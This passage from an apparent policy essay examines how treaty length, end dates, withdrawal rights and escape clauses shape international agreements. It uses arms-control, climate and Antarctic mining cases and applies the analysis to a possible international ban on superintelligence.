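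The effect of a treaty's length also depends on whether luck changes while the treaty is in force. In Koremenos's learning model, chance decides the division of gains once, so a state that loses goes on losing until the treaty ends. But suppose chance decides each year which coast the cod go to. Over twenty years, each country would have good and bad years, and the chance that a given country loses money overall would fall from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent. A long treaty is then safer than a one-year treaty, even for a government that dislikes risk. The argument for lasting rules is therefore strongest when they will apply to many separate events whose effects even out, and weaker when one early event settles who wins.

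### States that expect to grow stronger

Governments that do not know who will gain from a treaty may still have firm views about which of them is gaining power. In *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010), the legal scholar Meyer argued that when a rising state accepts a treaty that is hard to leave, it commits itself to terms that reflect its present weakness, when it could bargain for better ones later. Such a state will often demand either a larger share of the benefits now or an easier way out, such as a sunset clause, a withdrawal clause or a less binding legal form.

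Suppose the cod ban produces 20 million a year for certain, and each country's share reflects its bargaining power. Maravia can command 40 per cent today and 60 per cent in ten years. Under two ten-year treaties, it would receive 8 million a year and then 12 million, or 200 million in all. A single twenty-year treaty on today's terms would give it only 160 million. Maravia will therefore insist on an end date after ten years, or on 10 million a year from the start. Norland can accept either, since it too would receive 200 million both ways. If the states agree about which of them is gaining bargaining power and how fast, that state can be compensated for a long commitment.

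A long treaty is much harder to agree on if each state expects to grow stronger relative to the other. If the ban produces 20 million a year, two equally strong countries might split it evenly today, while each expects to command 60 per cent of it in ten years. Each then expects 100 million from a ten-year treaty and 120 million from the next one, so it wants at least 11 million a year to sign for twenty years. No division of 20 million can give both countries that much, though a ten-year treaty at 10 million a year each would still suit them. The United States and China could be in a similar position if each expects its lead in AI to grow.

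Meyer used the argument to explain why weak agreements often develop into more demanding ones, and why treaties among many states tend to be easier to leave than those between two. The coffee agreements fit the argument fairly well. The growing African exporters accepted quotas they disliked once the quotas could be changed after three years, so a rising state may tolerate a poor bargain if it can renegotiate soon enough.

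### Governments that may lose office

So far we have treated each state as a single actor with stable aims, but a new government may dislike its predecessor's treaties. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models talks between two governments, one of which may lose an election. Any agreement they reach before the election becomes the starting point for later renegotiation. The threat of replacement can help the talks succeed or cause them to fail, depending on how the governments' disagreements with each other interact with their disagreements with voters.

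Suppose Maravia's government supports the cod ban but its opposition wants to reopen the strait. Norland might offer generous terms now, hoping that the ban will become popular enough for any government to keep. Or it might decide that a concession to a government about to lose office would be wasted. In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) found that a state's offer before an election in the other country can influence the political contest there. They also questioned the common belief that hawkish leaders have a natural advantage in bargaining.

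If a ban expires just after an election, a new government that opposes it can end it by declining to renew. To escape an indefinite ban, that government would have to withdraw from it or break it, which may attract more criticism. Supporters of a treaty who fear losing office may therefore want a longer term than the insurance theory predicts, though a partner that doubts that the next government will comply may not value the extra years.

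*No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) reports an experiment on how policymakers react when they doubt that their own country will keep its commitments. The researchers asked 95 senior American policy figures, including former members of Congress and officials from the Treasury and the US Trade Representative's office, whether they would sign a trade agreement. Half the descriptions of the agreement, assigned at random, included a body that would promptly punish violations. The researchers then told the participants that the United States had a 50 per cent chance of failing to meet its obligations, and asked again.

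At first, 61 of the 95 participants put their chance of signing above 60 per cent, but after the warning only 36 did. The average stated chance of signing fell by roughly 15 percentage points. The fall was about 3 points larger when the treaty had formal enforcement, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants seemed to dislike breaking promises even when no institution would punish them. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggested that participants feared informal retaliation or damage to the country's reputation.

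This result supports Koremenos's assumption that governments may stay out of an agreement if they think circumstances will make it hard to keep. A longer commitment leaves more time for such circumstances to arise. If the risk of a breach is 5 per cent each year, for example, the chance of at least one passes 50 per cent in the fourteenth year. An end date might reassure a leader worried about this, since a treaty that has expired can't be broken. However, the experiment did not vary the length of the treaty. The researchers also reminded every participant that a breach could harm the country's credibility, which may have strengthened the reaction. Policymakers might also judge a security treaty differently from a trade agreement.

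The researchers also measured patience by offering participants a choice between $100 within thirty days and a larger prize within sixty. The most patient participants' chance of signing fell by about 11 percentage points more than that of the least patient, after controlling for attitudes to risk. Patience was not assigned at random, so some other trait could explain the difference. But if the pattern holds more widely, the leaders who care most about the future are the most reluctant to make a promise their country may break. In Fearon's model, such leaders also hold out longest for better terms.

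## End dates compared with withdrawal rights

A government that doubts it can keep a promise forever can ask for a date on which the obligation ends for everyone, or for a right to withdraw on its own. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, Helfer classes a limited duration as a collective way of ending treaty obligations and withdrawal as a unilateral one.

The difference seems small when a treaty has only two members, since expiry and withdrawal both end the whole treaty. But suppose ten neighbouring countries have joined Norland and Maravia's cod ban. If the ban has a ten-year term, all twelve fleets may return to the strait when it runs out. If it has no end date and Maravia withdraws, the other eleven countries are still bound, and only Maravia's fleet may return.

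### Who has to act

When a treaty's term runs out, its supporters must act to save it, whereas under a withdrawal clause the state that wants to leave must act. The choice also affects who must act within a government. Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* the conventional view that an American president can withdraw from a treaty without the approval of Congress. A new treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so just over a third of senators can block a replacement for a treaty that has expired. They can't take the country out of a treaty that has no end date.

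Withdrawal is also a public act, unlike secret cheating. A state that follows the treaty's rules for leaving has broken no law, so its former partners can't take it to the treaty's tribunal for what it does afterwards. Its reputation may still suffer, and Helfer argued that this depends on whether the others see the departure as a response to changed circumstances or as a way to take the treaty's benefits and avoid its burdens. North Korea's exit from the NPT looked like the second, because the United States accused it of violating the treaty for years beforehand. If a treaty instead expires, no government has to explain why it is no longer bound.

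Few treaties lose members through withdrawal. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements in his study. An agreement with no end date therefore has a good chance of keeping all its members. These figures may overstate how well indefinite treaties keep their members, since many require little of them and some don't allow withdrawal.

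One departure can still lead to others, especially if the departing state benefits from the others' restraint. A few treaties end if too many parties leave. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, ends if withdrawals leave it with fewer than six parties. Without such a clause, a treaty stays in force however many parties leave.

### Notice and waiting periods

An end date gives every party years of warning, because they all know it from the day they sign. With a withdrawal right, the only guaranteed warning is the notice period. Six and twelve months are the most common lengths, although *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez 2016) points out that more than half of Koremenos's sample departs from the legal default of twelve months. A state that has given notice must keep obeying the treaty until the period ends, and even after leaving it remains responsible for any earlier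 breach.

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined these clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties, of which 60 per cent had one. Human rights agreements almost always did, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Koremenos and Nau distinguished notice periods from waiting periods, the initial years in which no state may leave, and found that each goes with a different problem:

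- Treaties that states are tempted to cheat on tend to have longer notice periods.
- Treaties that address a commitment problem, in which a government may later want to go back on a promise it now means to keep, tend to have longer waiting periods.

A notice period gives the other parties time to respond, which reduces what a state can gain by leaving suddenly. A waiting period holds a new government to its predecessor's promise. The Paris climate agreement has both. No state could give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until November 2020, the day after the election he lost. His successor rejoined within months. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the waiting period had passed, so leaving took only a year.

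Some treaties also keep part of the obligation in force after a state has left. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for another ten, fifteen or twenty years, so a government that withdraws gets little immediate relief.

Notice is useful only if it gives the other parties time to respond. Twelve months might be enough for Norland to refit its trawlers after Maravia announces that it will fish again. Under a ban on superintelligence, a state could build data centres for permitted purposes first and give notice afterwards. If it then needed only a few months to train a prohibited system, a six-month notice period would give its rivals little time to stop it or catch up. They would have to rely on spotting the preparations, and an exit clause would not help them do that.

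### How the threat of leaving affects bargaining

A right to leave can help a state in negotiations even if the state never uses it. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, in the 1980s. It stopped funding both organisations, pressed them to change, and later rejoined. At the end of the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old trade agreement and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the organisation's whole package of rules or lose the benefits of membership.

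These tactics depended on a country's size. Helfer imagines low-lying countries making concessions to keep a large manufacturing country in a climate treaty, but nobody would concede much to keep a country with few factories. An end date spreads bargaining power more evenly if renewal needs everyone's consent, because even the smallest of the twelve fishing countries can then block renewal. But it can do so only once a term, while a large state can threaten to withdraw at any time after the waiting period.

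The legal scholar John Setear, who studied the treaties protecting the ozone layer, argued that a bar on leaving is presumably best, because it forces states to think about their future dealings. Helfer objected that Setear was considering a treaty that every relevant state had already joined. A state still deciding whether to join may refuse if it can't leave later. Helfer thinks negotiators should set conditions for withdrawal that are easy enough to attract members and strict enough to deter opportunists.

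Denying states a right to withdraw doesn't always keep them in, either. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland left UNESCO in the 1950s, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause at the time. All four returned within a few years and agreed to be treated as if they had only stopped taking part. Their return repaired the damage because they could resume their seats, but a return would repair much less if a state had used its absence to build a weapon that the treaty prohibited.

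Helfer also cites an experiment in which players of a prisoner's dilemma could take a fixed payment and leave. The experimenters expected cooperative players to leave, because they earned less than the cheats, but the cheats were more likely to leave. Perhaps a withdrawal right removes members that would have cheated anyway. But players who left the experiment had no further dealings with the group, whereas a state that leaves a ban on a dangerous technology can still harm the states that stay.

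### How a known end date changes conduct before it arrives

Supporters of an unlimited NPT warned that an end date would encourage states to have weapons ready by then. The economist Bård Harstad has modelled a related problem in climate agreements, where upcoming talks discourage useful investment.

Suppose Norland can build fish farms for 20 million. While the strait is closed, the farms save it 3 million a year for ten years, or 30 million in all, so they are worth building. But the farms also make the ban less costly for Norland, so when the treaty expires Maravia can demand better terms for renewing it. If the two countries split the saving evenly from then on, Norland keeps only 1.5 million a year. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The table shows how Norland's return depends on the time left on the treaty when it builds the farms. It is a simplified illustration that ignores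 discounting and does not come from Harstad's papers.

| Years left on the treaty | Saving kept before expiry | Saving kept after expiry | Total | Does Norland build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 million | 0 | 30 million | Yes |
| 5 | 15 million | 7.5 million | 22.5 million | Yes |
| 3 | 9 million | 10.5 million | 19.5 million | No |
| 1 | 3 million | 13.5 million | 16.5 million | No |

A similar complaint has arisen in real climate talks. The Belfer Center brief quotes a 2008 newspaper report that countries seeking concessions thought Denmark had a built-in advantage because it already used more renewable energy. A government has less reason to build wind farms if it expects other countries to cite them as grounds for demanding concessions.

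*Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) assumes that several countries pollute, invest in technology and negotiate repeatedly. A treaty can limit their emissions but can't set how much they invest. The paper finds that countries invest too little if the treaty is short or close to its expiry date. To make up for this, the best treaty sets stricter limits if it is short, and tightens them as it nears its end. In the cod example, a stricter limit on coastal fishing in the treaty's last few years would make farmed fish more valuable and might persuade Norland to build after all.

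*The Dynamics of Climate Agreements* (Harstad 2016) finds that a short treaty can be worse than none. In its model, countries without a treaty pollute too much and invest too little, but short-term limits on emissions leave every country worse off still, because they all invest less before the next talks. Longer and tougher agreements are better where intellectual property rights are weak, because a country whose inventions benefit others for free already has too little reason to invest, and frequent talks weaken that reason further.

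Harstad's remedy is a long treaty that the parties can renegotiate while it is in force. In an earlier version of the paper, he found that this produces the best possible outcome. According to an article from the University of Oslo, he reasons that a country that has invested heavily can meet its existing obligations cheaply even if the talks fail, so the others can't use its investment to demand more from it. He points to trade agreements, which the parties renegotiate without letting them expire.

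This remedy conflicts with Koremenos's learning model, in which the winner shares its gains at renewal because it would otherwise lose the treaty. If the old terms stay in force until everyone accepts new ones, the winner can refuse to change them. Harstad's long treaty protects countries against losing the return on what they build, and Koremenos's trial term protects them against bad luck, so the choice depends on which risk worries the parties more.

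*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models countries that choose whether to join a treaty and how long to commit. If the treaty can specify both emissions and investment, its members avoid the hold-up problem, but most countries stay out and enjoy the cleaner air without contributing. More may join if the treaty leaves investment out, because only a large coalition then commits for a long term. A country whose absence would make the coalition too small has a reason to join, since staying out would lead to a short treaty and weak investment by the others. The Belfer Center brief's advice on matching a treaty's length to its membership rests on this reasoning. The reasoning holds only if the members would settle for a short treaty when a country stays out, and a large country might doubt that they would.

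The climate models apply less directly to arms, because they study investment that makes a treaty easier to keep, and a state can also invest in preparing to do without one. Suppose that Norland spends 20 million on new trawlers and leaves them in port. The trawlers earn nothing during the ban but would bring in 6 million a year if the ban lapsed. Norland now has less to lose from failed talks, so if the countries split the remaining gains from renewal evenly, its share goes up by 3 million a year. Over a ten-year renewal that comes to 30 million, which is more than the trawlers cost. Maravia has the same incentive, so both countries may waste money on fleets that neither wants to use.

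A fixed term can therefore discourage investment that makes a ban easier to live with and encourage preparation for its end. Under a ten-year ban on superintelligence, that preparation might include stockpiling chips, securing electricity and keeping research teams together. Negotiators could restrict these activities too, but each restriction would make joining less attractive and need its own inspections. An indefinite ban with an easy withdrawal clause would still leave states an incentive to prepare, since they could leave at any time, but they would not all have the same date to prepare for.

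### New START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and Russia have tried both arrangements. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. Its term was ten years, which the parties could extend by up to five. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that a country facing strong defences would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

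New START's first term was due to end in February 2021. Russia had offered a five-year extension without conditions, but the Trump administration wanted a wider agreement that would cover more kinds of warheads and eventually include China. The approaching end date gave the administration a chance to press for one, but it left office without reaching one. President Biden accepted the full five years two days before the treaty would have expired. He didn't need another Senate vote because the treaty provided for an extension.

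New START weakened before its term ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation and stopped exchanging data, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty had no clause allowing a suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. The treaty expired in February 2026. Either country can still restrain itself voluntarily, and in September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. But neither country now has to give the other inspections or data under New START.

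The United States ended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on its own. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia objected but could not keep it in force. The day after the treaty ended, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear weapons treaty that had never entered into force. But the withdrawal did not stop the two governments from cooperating on arms, since they had signed a new agreement on strategic warheads in May, during the notice period.

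The treaty with no end date lasted thirty years, and the one with an end date lasted fifteen. We can't conclude from two treaties that the difference in their terms was responsible, because they restricted different weapons and the relationship between the countries had changed. The two cases do show that unlimited duration does little to protect a treaty if one powerful member wants to leave. They also suggest that an end date has an effect of its own, because the United States had to announce its withdrawal and give a reason in 2001, while the legal limits disappeared in 2026 without either government having to give notice.

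New START limited deployed warheads but not those in storage, so its expiry in February left both countries free to load more of their stored warheads onto existing missiles. New submarines and missile silos take years to build, so it is too early to tell how much the end of the treaty will affect their arsenals.

### Why temporary suspension suits tariffs better

An escape clause is a third, less drastic option, because a state that uses it remains a party to the treaty. Most trade agreements have one.

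*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) explains why governments would want such a clause. In its model, two governments set trade barriers each year. Each would benefit from low barriers on both sides, but pressure from its own firms varies unpredictably. When that pressure is high, a government can keep to the agreement, break it for good, or suspend it and pay a penalty. The penalty has to fall within a certain range, as a simplified example shows.

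Suppose that future cooperation is worth 10 to a government:

- With a penalty of 4, it complies if raising tariffs would gain it only 3. If it would gain 15, it pays the penalty, raises tariffs and returns to the agreement afterwards.
- With a penalty of 12, it would rather leave for good when the gain is 15, because leaving costs it only 10.
- With a penalty of 1, it suspends the agreement even for a gain of 3, and the agreement restrains it very little.

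Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since governments need not fear being trapped in a bad year. They expect renegotiating a whole agreement to be harder and to succeed less often. Their evidence on penalties comes mainly from trade law. Under the old rules of world trade, a country that used the main escape clause owed compensation to exporters or faced retaliation, and governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the cheaper rules against dumping, meaning the sale of exports at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

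The penalty may matter less than the model implies. Helfer reports later research that found compensation and retaliation under the escape clause came to play only a trivial role. The World Trade Organization now relies more on conditions that a government must prove it has met. Other members can challenge its case, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

Arms control treaties rarely have escape clauses, and Rosendorff and Milner cite as examples the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and most of the agreements from the strategic arms talks of the 1970s. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands at home over arms, because interest groups are less involved and the military often takes part in the negotiations. By that reasoning, a ban on superintelligence might well need an escape clause, since AI companies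 and their investors would gain a great deal from suspending it.

A stronger reason to leave out an escape clause is that a single suspension can do permanent damage. In the trade model, a government that suspends the agreement returns to it the next year, and both sides can cooperate much as before. This is roughly true of tariffs. After taxing foreign steel for three years, a government can remove the tax and compensate its partners, though exporters will have lost sales and some workers their jobs. But if the cod stock is so small that one season of trawling would wipe it out, an escape clause that allows one season would defeat the cod ban.

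A superintelligence ban would be closer to the second case. A state that suspended it for a year and built a prohibited system could promise to switch the system off, but other governments might be unable to confirm that it had deleted every copy. The state would also keep what it had learned. If the system escaped control, there might be no later chance to penalize the state. Even a state that wanted the ban to last would have reason to suspend it first if it expected a rival to do so soon.

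Irreversibility is a matter of degree and need not apply to every part of a treaty. Governments can dismantle missile defences but cannot undo what they learned from testing them. For instance, a superintelligence ban could let a state postpone a report or inspection during a natural disaster, as long as others could check afterwards that it had not used the delay to build anything prohibited. It would be much harder to limit an exemption from the prohibition itself to a fixed period.

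## Weapons and mining bans with no end date

Koremenos says that states need a finite term to reach agreement when they are very uncertain about the consequences. Several well-known bans seem to contradict her, because their members gave up a weapon or a resource with no end date and without knowing its future value. One clear counterexample would refute her claim. But the five treaties below can't show how often uncertain states accept an open-ended ban, since all five are cases in which states did.

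| Ban | Scheduled review | Right to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | One conference after five years | Three months' notice |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | None, but a joint commission meets if either side asks | Six months' notice |
| Antarctic mining ban (Madrid Protocol), 1991 | None for 50 years, then a conference if a voting member asks | Two years' notice, and only after an attempt to lift the ban has stalled |
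| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | About every five years | 90 days' notice |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | One conference after five years, then others on request | Six months' notice, extended if the state is at war |

The biological, chemical and INF treaties let a state leave only if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but each state judges this for itself.

### Biological weapons

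In 1969 Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, while the Soviet Union wanted a single treaty that also covered chemical weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's negotiating history of the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States sided with Britain because it thought biological weapons would be easier to ban. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and many states kept them to deter attack, so American officials thought those states would want reliable assurance that others had disarmed. President Nixon renounced biological warfare in November 1969, and in 1971 the Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty.

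Most governments seemed to give up little by signing. The United States had already ended its programme, and Canada, Sweden and Britain said they had no biological weapons and no plans to make any. But the weapons may have been useful. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the American programme just as it was succeeding after 25 years of work.

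Nobody could know how useful biological weapons would become, either. Scientists first joined DNA from different organisms in 1972, the year the convention opened for signature. The drafters dealt with this uncertainty by writing a broad definition instead of a list of germs. Article I bans any biological agent, whatever its origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so it covers organisms that nobody had yet made. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in a legal commentary on the convention, noted that no party had ever proposed an amendment.

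The Soviet Union broke its promise. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates a massive expansion of the Soviet programme to the end of 1971, just as governments were finishing the treaty. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities and used molecular genetics to try to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site inspections from the British draft, so other members had no right to check compliance. In 1992 the United States forced President Yeltsin to admit that the programme had existed and had continued until that March. Talks on access to Russia's military laboratories broke down in 1996. The Washington Times (April 2025) described an American government report that found Russia still had an offensive programme.

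The Soviet signature is therefore poor evidence that a government unsure about a technology will accept open-ended restraint, because the Soviet Union did not restrain itself. A ten-year term would probably have made no difference to it. It also had little reason to withdraw, since withdrawing would have drawn attention to its programme and freed its rivals to restart theirs. The convention counts against the finite-term prediction mainly because so many other states accepted it, though most of them had no programme to give up.

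### Chemical weapons

Governments took another two decades to agree on a ban on chemical weapons. They already knew much about what these weapons could do, because gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War. They were mainly unsure whether other states would secretly keep their stocks. Koremenos and colleagues argued that flexibility doesn't help with that kind of uncertainty, and the negotiators relied on declarations and inspections instead. The convention has unlimited duration, according to *Article XVI Duration and Withdrawal* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, which is consistent with the theory.

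Inspections have worked well for the chemical weapons that states declared. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, inspectors had visited China more than 500 times by 2024 and verified that it had dismantled its small programme. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in 2023.

Undeclared weapons remain a problem. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* quotes an American finding that Russia keeps a secret programme and has used chemical weapons in two assassination attempts. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) notes that European governments reported the use of epibatidine, a poison found in dart frogs, in 2026. They accused Russia of using it against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American advocacy group,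 proposed inspecting suspect Russian sites and suspending Russia's voting rights if it refused. Her proposal depends on Russia remaining a member, since inspectors have no right to enter a country that has left.

### Intermediate-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy, within three years, all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and barred them from building or keeping any afterwards. Each government knew what both sides were giving up, because the treaty named the existing missile types and came with a list of how many each side had.

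Before agreeing to a complete ban, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed at Reykjavik in October 1986 to limit each side to 100 warheads, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. A complete ban is easier to check than a limit because finding a single missile is enough to prove a violation.

The long-term effects were harder to predict. The treaty left China and other countries free to build the same missiles, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. By 2013 the United States was accusing Russia of breaking the treaty, and Russia made accusations of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, citing Russian violations, and suspended its participation the same day. Russia suspended its participation too, so neither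 side was observing the treaty during the notice period. The treaty lapsed on 2 August.

The lack of an end date fits the theory fairly well, because the treaty's immediate effects were clear when the two governments signed it. They had destroyed the missiles by mid-1991, so even a ten-year term would have secured much of the benefit.

### Anti-personnel mines

Rules agreed in 1980 only restricted the use of landmines "where feasible". According to a paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, those rules put military needs ahead of civilian lives. The 1997 Mine Ban Convention bans the weapon completely and allows no reservations, so a country can't join but exempt its own border. The encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty* lists the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan among the countries that have never joined.

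More than 160 countries did join the mine ban. Most expected to lose little by giving up mines, but that depended on their neighbours. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided that they might need mines after all. They began to withdraw in 2025 and had all left by the end of February 2026.

The convention's rule on war may have encouraged them to leave early, since a government that fears an invasion has to complete its withdrawal before one begins. Ukraine was already at war, so it could not have left in the same way.

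The withdrawals partly support Koremenos's insurance theory. Later events changed the ban's value to each member, and those that came to see it as a burden wanted to leave. But the ban had no end date, and the right to withdraw gave them the protection that she expects a finite term to provide. Withdrawal also left the ban in force for everyone else. The convention took effect in March 1999, so a 25-year term would have expired in March 2024. All the members would then have had to decide, during a European war, whether to renew the ban.

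### The Antarctic mining ban

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and most others don't recognise their claims. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set this dispute aside but did not settle who could mine there. By the late 1980s nobody had found a deposit worth mining. Geologists thought the Antarctic Peninsula might contain copper, gold and silver, and a rock formation farther inland might contain platinum. But ice covers 98 per cent of the continent, and the same minerals were plentiful elsewhere.

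Governments therefore didn't know whether there was anything to gain, when mining might pay or who would profit. Argentina, Britain and Chile all claim the Antarctic Peninsula, so even a discovery there would not have shown who owned the minerals.

They first tried to write rules for mining. After six years of negotiation, they finished the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington in June 1988. It allowed mining under strict controls, on terms that had to be acceptable both to countries with territorial claims and to those that rejected the claims. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says they were keen to finish because the United Nations was taking more interest in the continent and because, from 1991, any voting member of the Antarctic Treaty could call a conference to review the treaty.

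The minerals convention could not take effect unless every country with a claim joined. According to The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016), Australia and France shocked the other members in 1989 by refusing to join, and pressed for a ban on mining instead. A ban was probably easier to agree on because, with no mining, governments didn't have to settle ownership or decide who would license the mines and share the profits.

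### The American demand for a way out

By the spring of 1991 most governments had accepted a ban on Antarctic mining, but they still disagreed about how a later generation could lift it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground* (1991) quotes the chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, as saying it would last at least 50 years but was "not a permanent ban".

In June the United States blocked the signing. The other 25 voting members were ready to go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. A British minister told Parliament on 26 June that the talks had failed over the article on review, and that the Americans wanted more time to consider how members could amend the ban (Hansard, 1991). On 3 July President Bush announced that the United States would sign. In his statement, he referred to other countries' alternative to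 the American proposal for lifting the ban (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

The members signed the final text in October. Article 7 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, and Article 25 sets out how the prohibition could end. Until 2048, the voting members can change it only by unanimous agreement. After that, a different procedure becomes available:

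1. Any voting member may ask for a review conference.
2. The conference may adopt an amendment to lift the ban if a majority of all the parties agree, including at least 20 of the 26 countries that were voting members in 1991. The amendment must include binding rules for deciding whether and how mining may take place, and these rules must protect both the countries with claims and those without.
3. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the current voting members have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones.
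4. If it has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice of withdrawal and leave two years later.

Suppose that in 2048 a conference adopts such an amendment and Australia refuses to ratify it. The ban remains in force, but from 2051 countries that want to mine may give notice of withdrawal, and they can leave as early as 2053. The clause probably met much of the American concern, because it prevents a single country's veto from binding the others permanently.

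Leaving under this clause is still difficult. A country that wants to mine can't leave unless at least 20 of the original voting members first adopt an amendment. That conference would also have to settle how to share control between countries that claim territory and countries that reject those claims, which the minerals convention failed to do. If a company found a rich deposit in 2030, its government would have no right under the protocol to withdraw. The government would also struggle to argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed, since governments already knew in 1991 that Antarctica might contain valuable minerals.

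Governments may have accepted such a long commitment because they expected any gain from mining to be distant. Suppose a deposit would bring a country a profit of $1 billion, and its government discounts future profits at 5 per cent a year. Giving up that profit costs $614 million in today's terms if it would come in ten years, but only $54 million if it would come in 60. Within 60 years, the members may also have lifted the ban.

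Maritime Professional's *ATCM Reaffirm Commitment to Ban on Mining in Antarctic* (2016) reports that the members reaffirmed the ban that year in a US-initiated resolution. They wanted to correct a common belief that the ban expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that 2048 is only the first year a member can request a review conference, and that no review takes place unless a member requests it. The ban has held so far, but it has not faced a hard test, because no country has had a profitable mine to give up.

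Of the five treaties, the Madrid Protocol most clearly contradicts the prediction that uncertain states need an end date. Its members were deeply uncertain about who would gain from mining, but they accepted a ban with no end date and almost no right to leave. They also provided for a later chance to reconsider, and the United States would not sign until it was satisfied with the terms. This supports the broader conjecture that uncertain states want some flexibility.

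### Why governments left out an end date

States may not mind giving up something of little value. This explains the Antarctic ban fairly well, and it explains why countries without biological weapons promised never to make them. It doesn't explain the INF Treaty, because both sides had spent heavily on their missiles and deployed many of them in the preceding decade. A ban's membership may also make the banned item look less useful than it is. Many of the countries that valued landmines most stayed out of the Mine Ban Convention, and the Soviet Union valued biological weapons enough to cheat.

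Equal obligations probably matter too. Coffee quotas gave each exporter a share to defend at the next negotiation, but a complete ban has no shares to divide. The American and Soviet co-chairmen who drafted the NPT also drafted the Biological Weapons Convention a few years later, and they reused the NPT's withdrawal clause but not its 25-year term. The State Department's history describes arguments over chemical weapons and inspections but none over how long the convention should last. Unlike the NPT, the convention applied the same rule to everyone, which may be why America's allies didn't insist on an end date this time.

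The same rule can affect countries very differently. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. While Finland belonged to the Mine Ban Convention, it probably gave up much more than Portugal did, because it has a long border with Russia. Equal obligations can help governments agree at the start, but they don't guarantee that every member will stay satisfied.

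An end date might also suggest that the banned activity will one day be acceptable. It is plausible that governments leave one out for this reason when they regard a weapon as immoral. The preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", which would be odd in a treaty that expired after ten years. But there is little direct evidence that this concern influenced the negotiators, and it can't explain the unlimited duration of the INF Treaty, since both governments kept nuclear missiles of other ranges. The Antarctic resolution of 2016 is better evidence that governments care about what an end date would suggest, because the members took the trouble to deny that their mining ban had one.

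Drafters may also have left out an end date partly because they copied a familiar pattern. The chemical weapons and INF treaties use almost the same withdrawal clause as the Biological Weapons Convention, and all three have unlimited duration. The drafters of commodity agreements similarly followed the UN's five-year limit.

The right to withdraw can also partly substitute for an end date. A state that can leave on three months' notice is legally committed for only three months at a time, although leaving may damage its reputation. This could explain why governments accepted unlimited duration in the four weapons treaties. In Koremenos's 2005 test, uncertainty predicted end dates but not withdrawal clauses, so states may not generally treat the two as substitutes.

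The long wait before any mine was likely to make a profit explains the Madrid Protocol's open-ended ban better than the right to withdraw does, because members have no practical way to leave before about 2053 unless everyone agrees. A government that expected a large profit within a few years would have given up far more by making the same commitment.

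## Who gains from AI restraint, and what a ban would reveal about it

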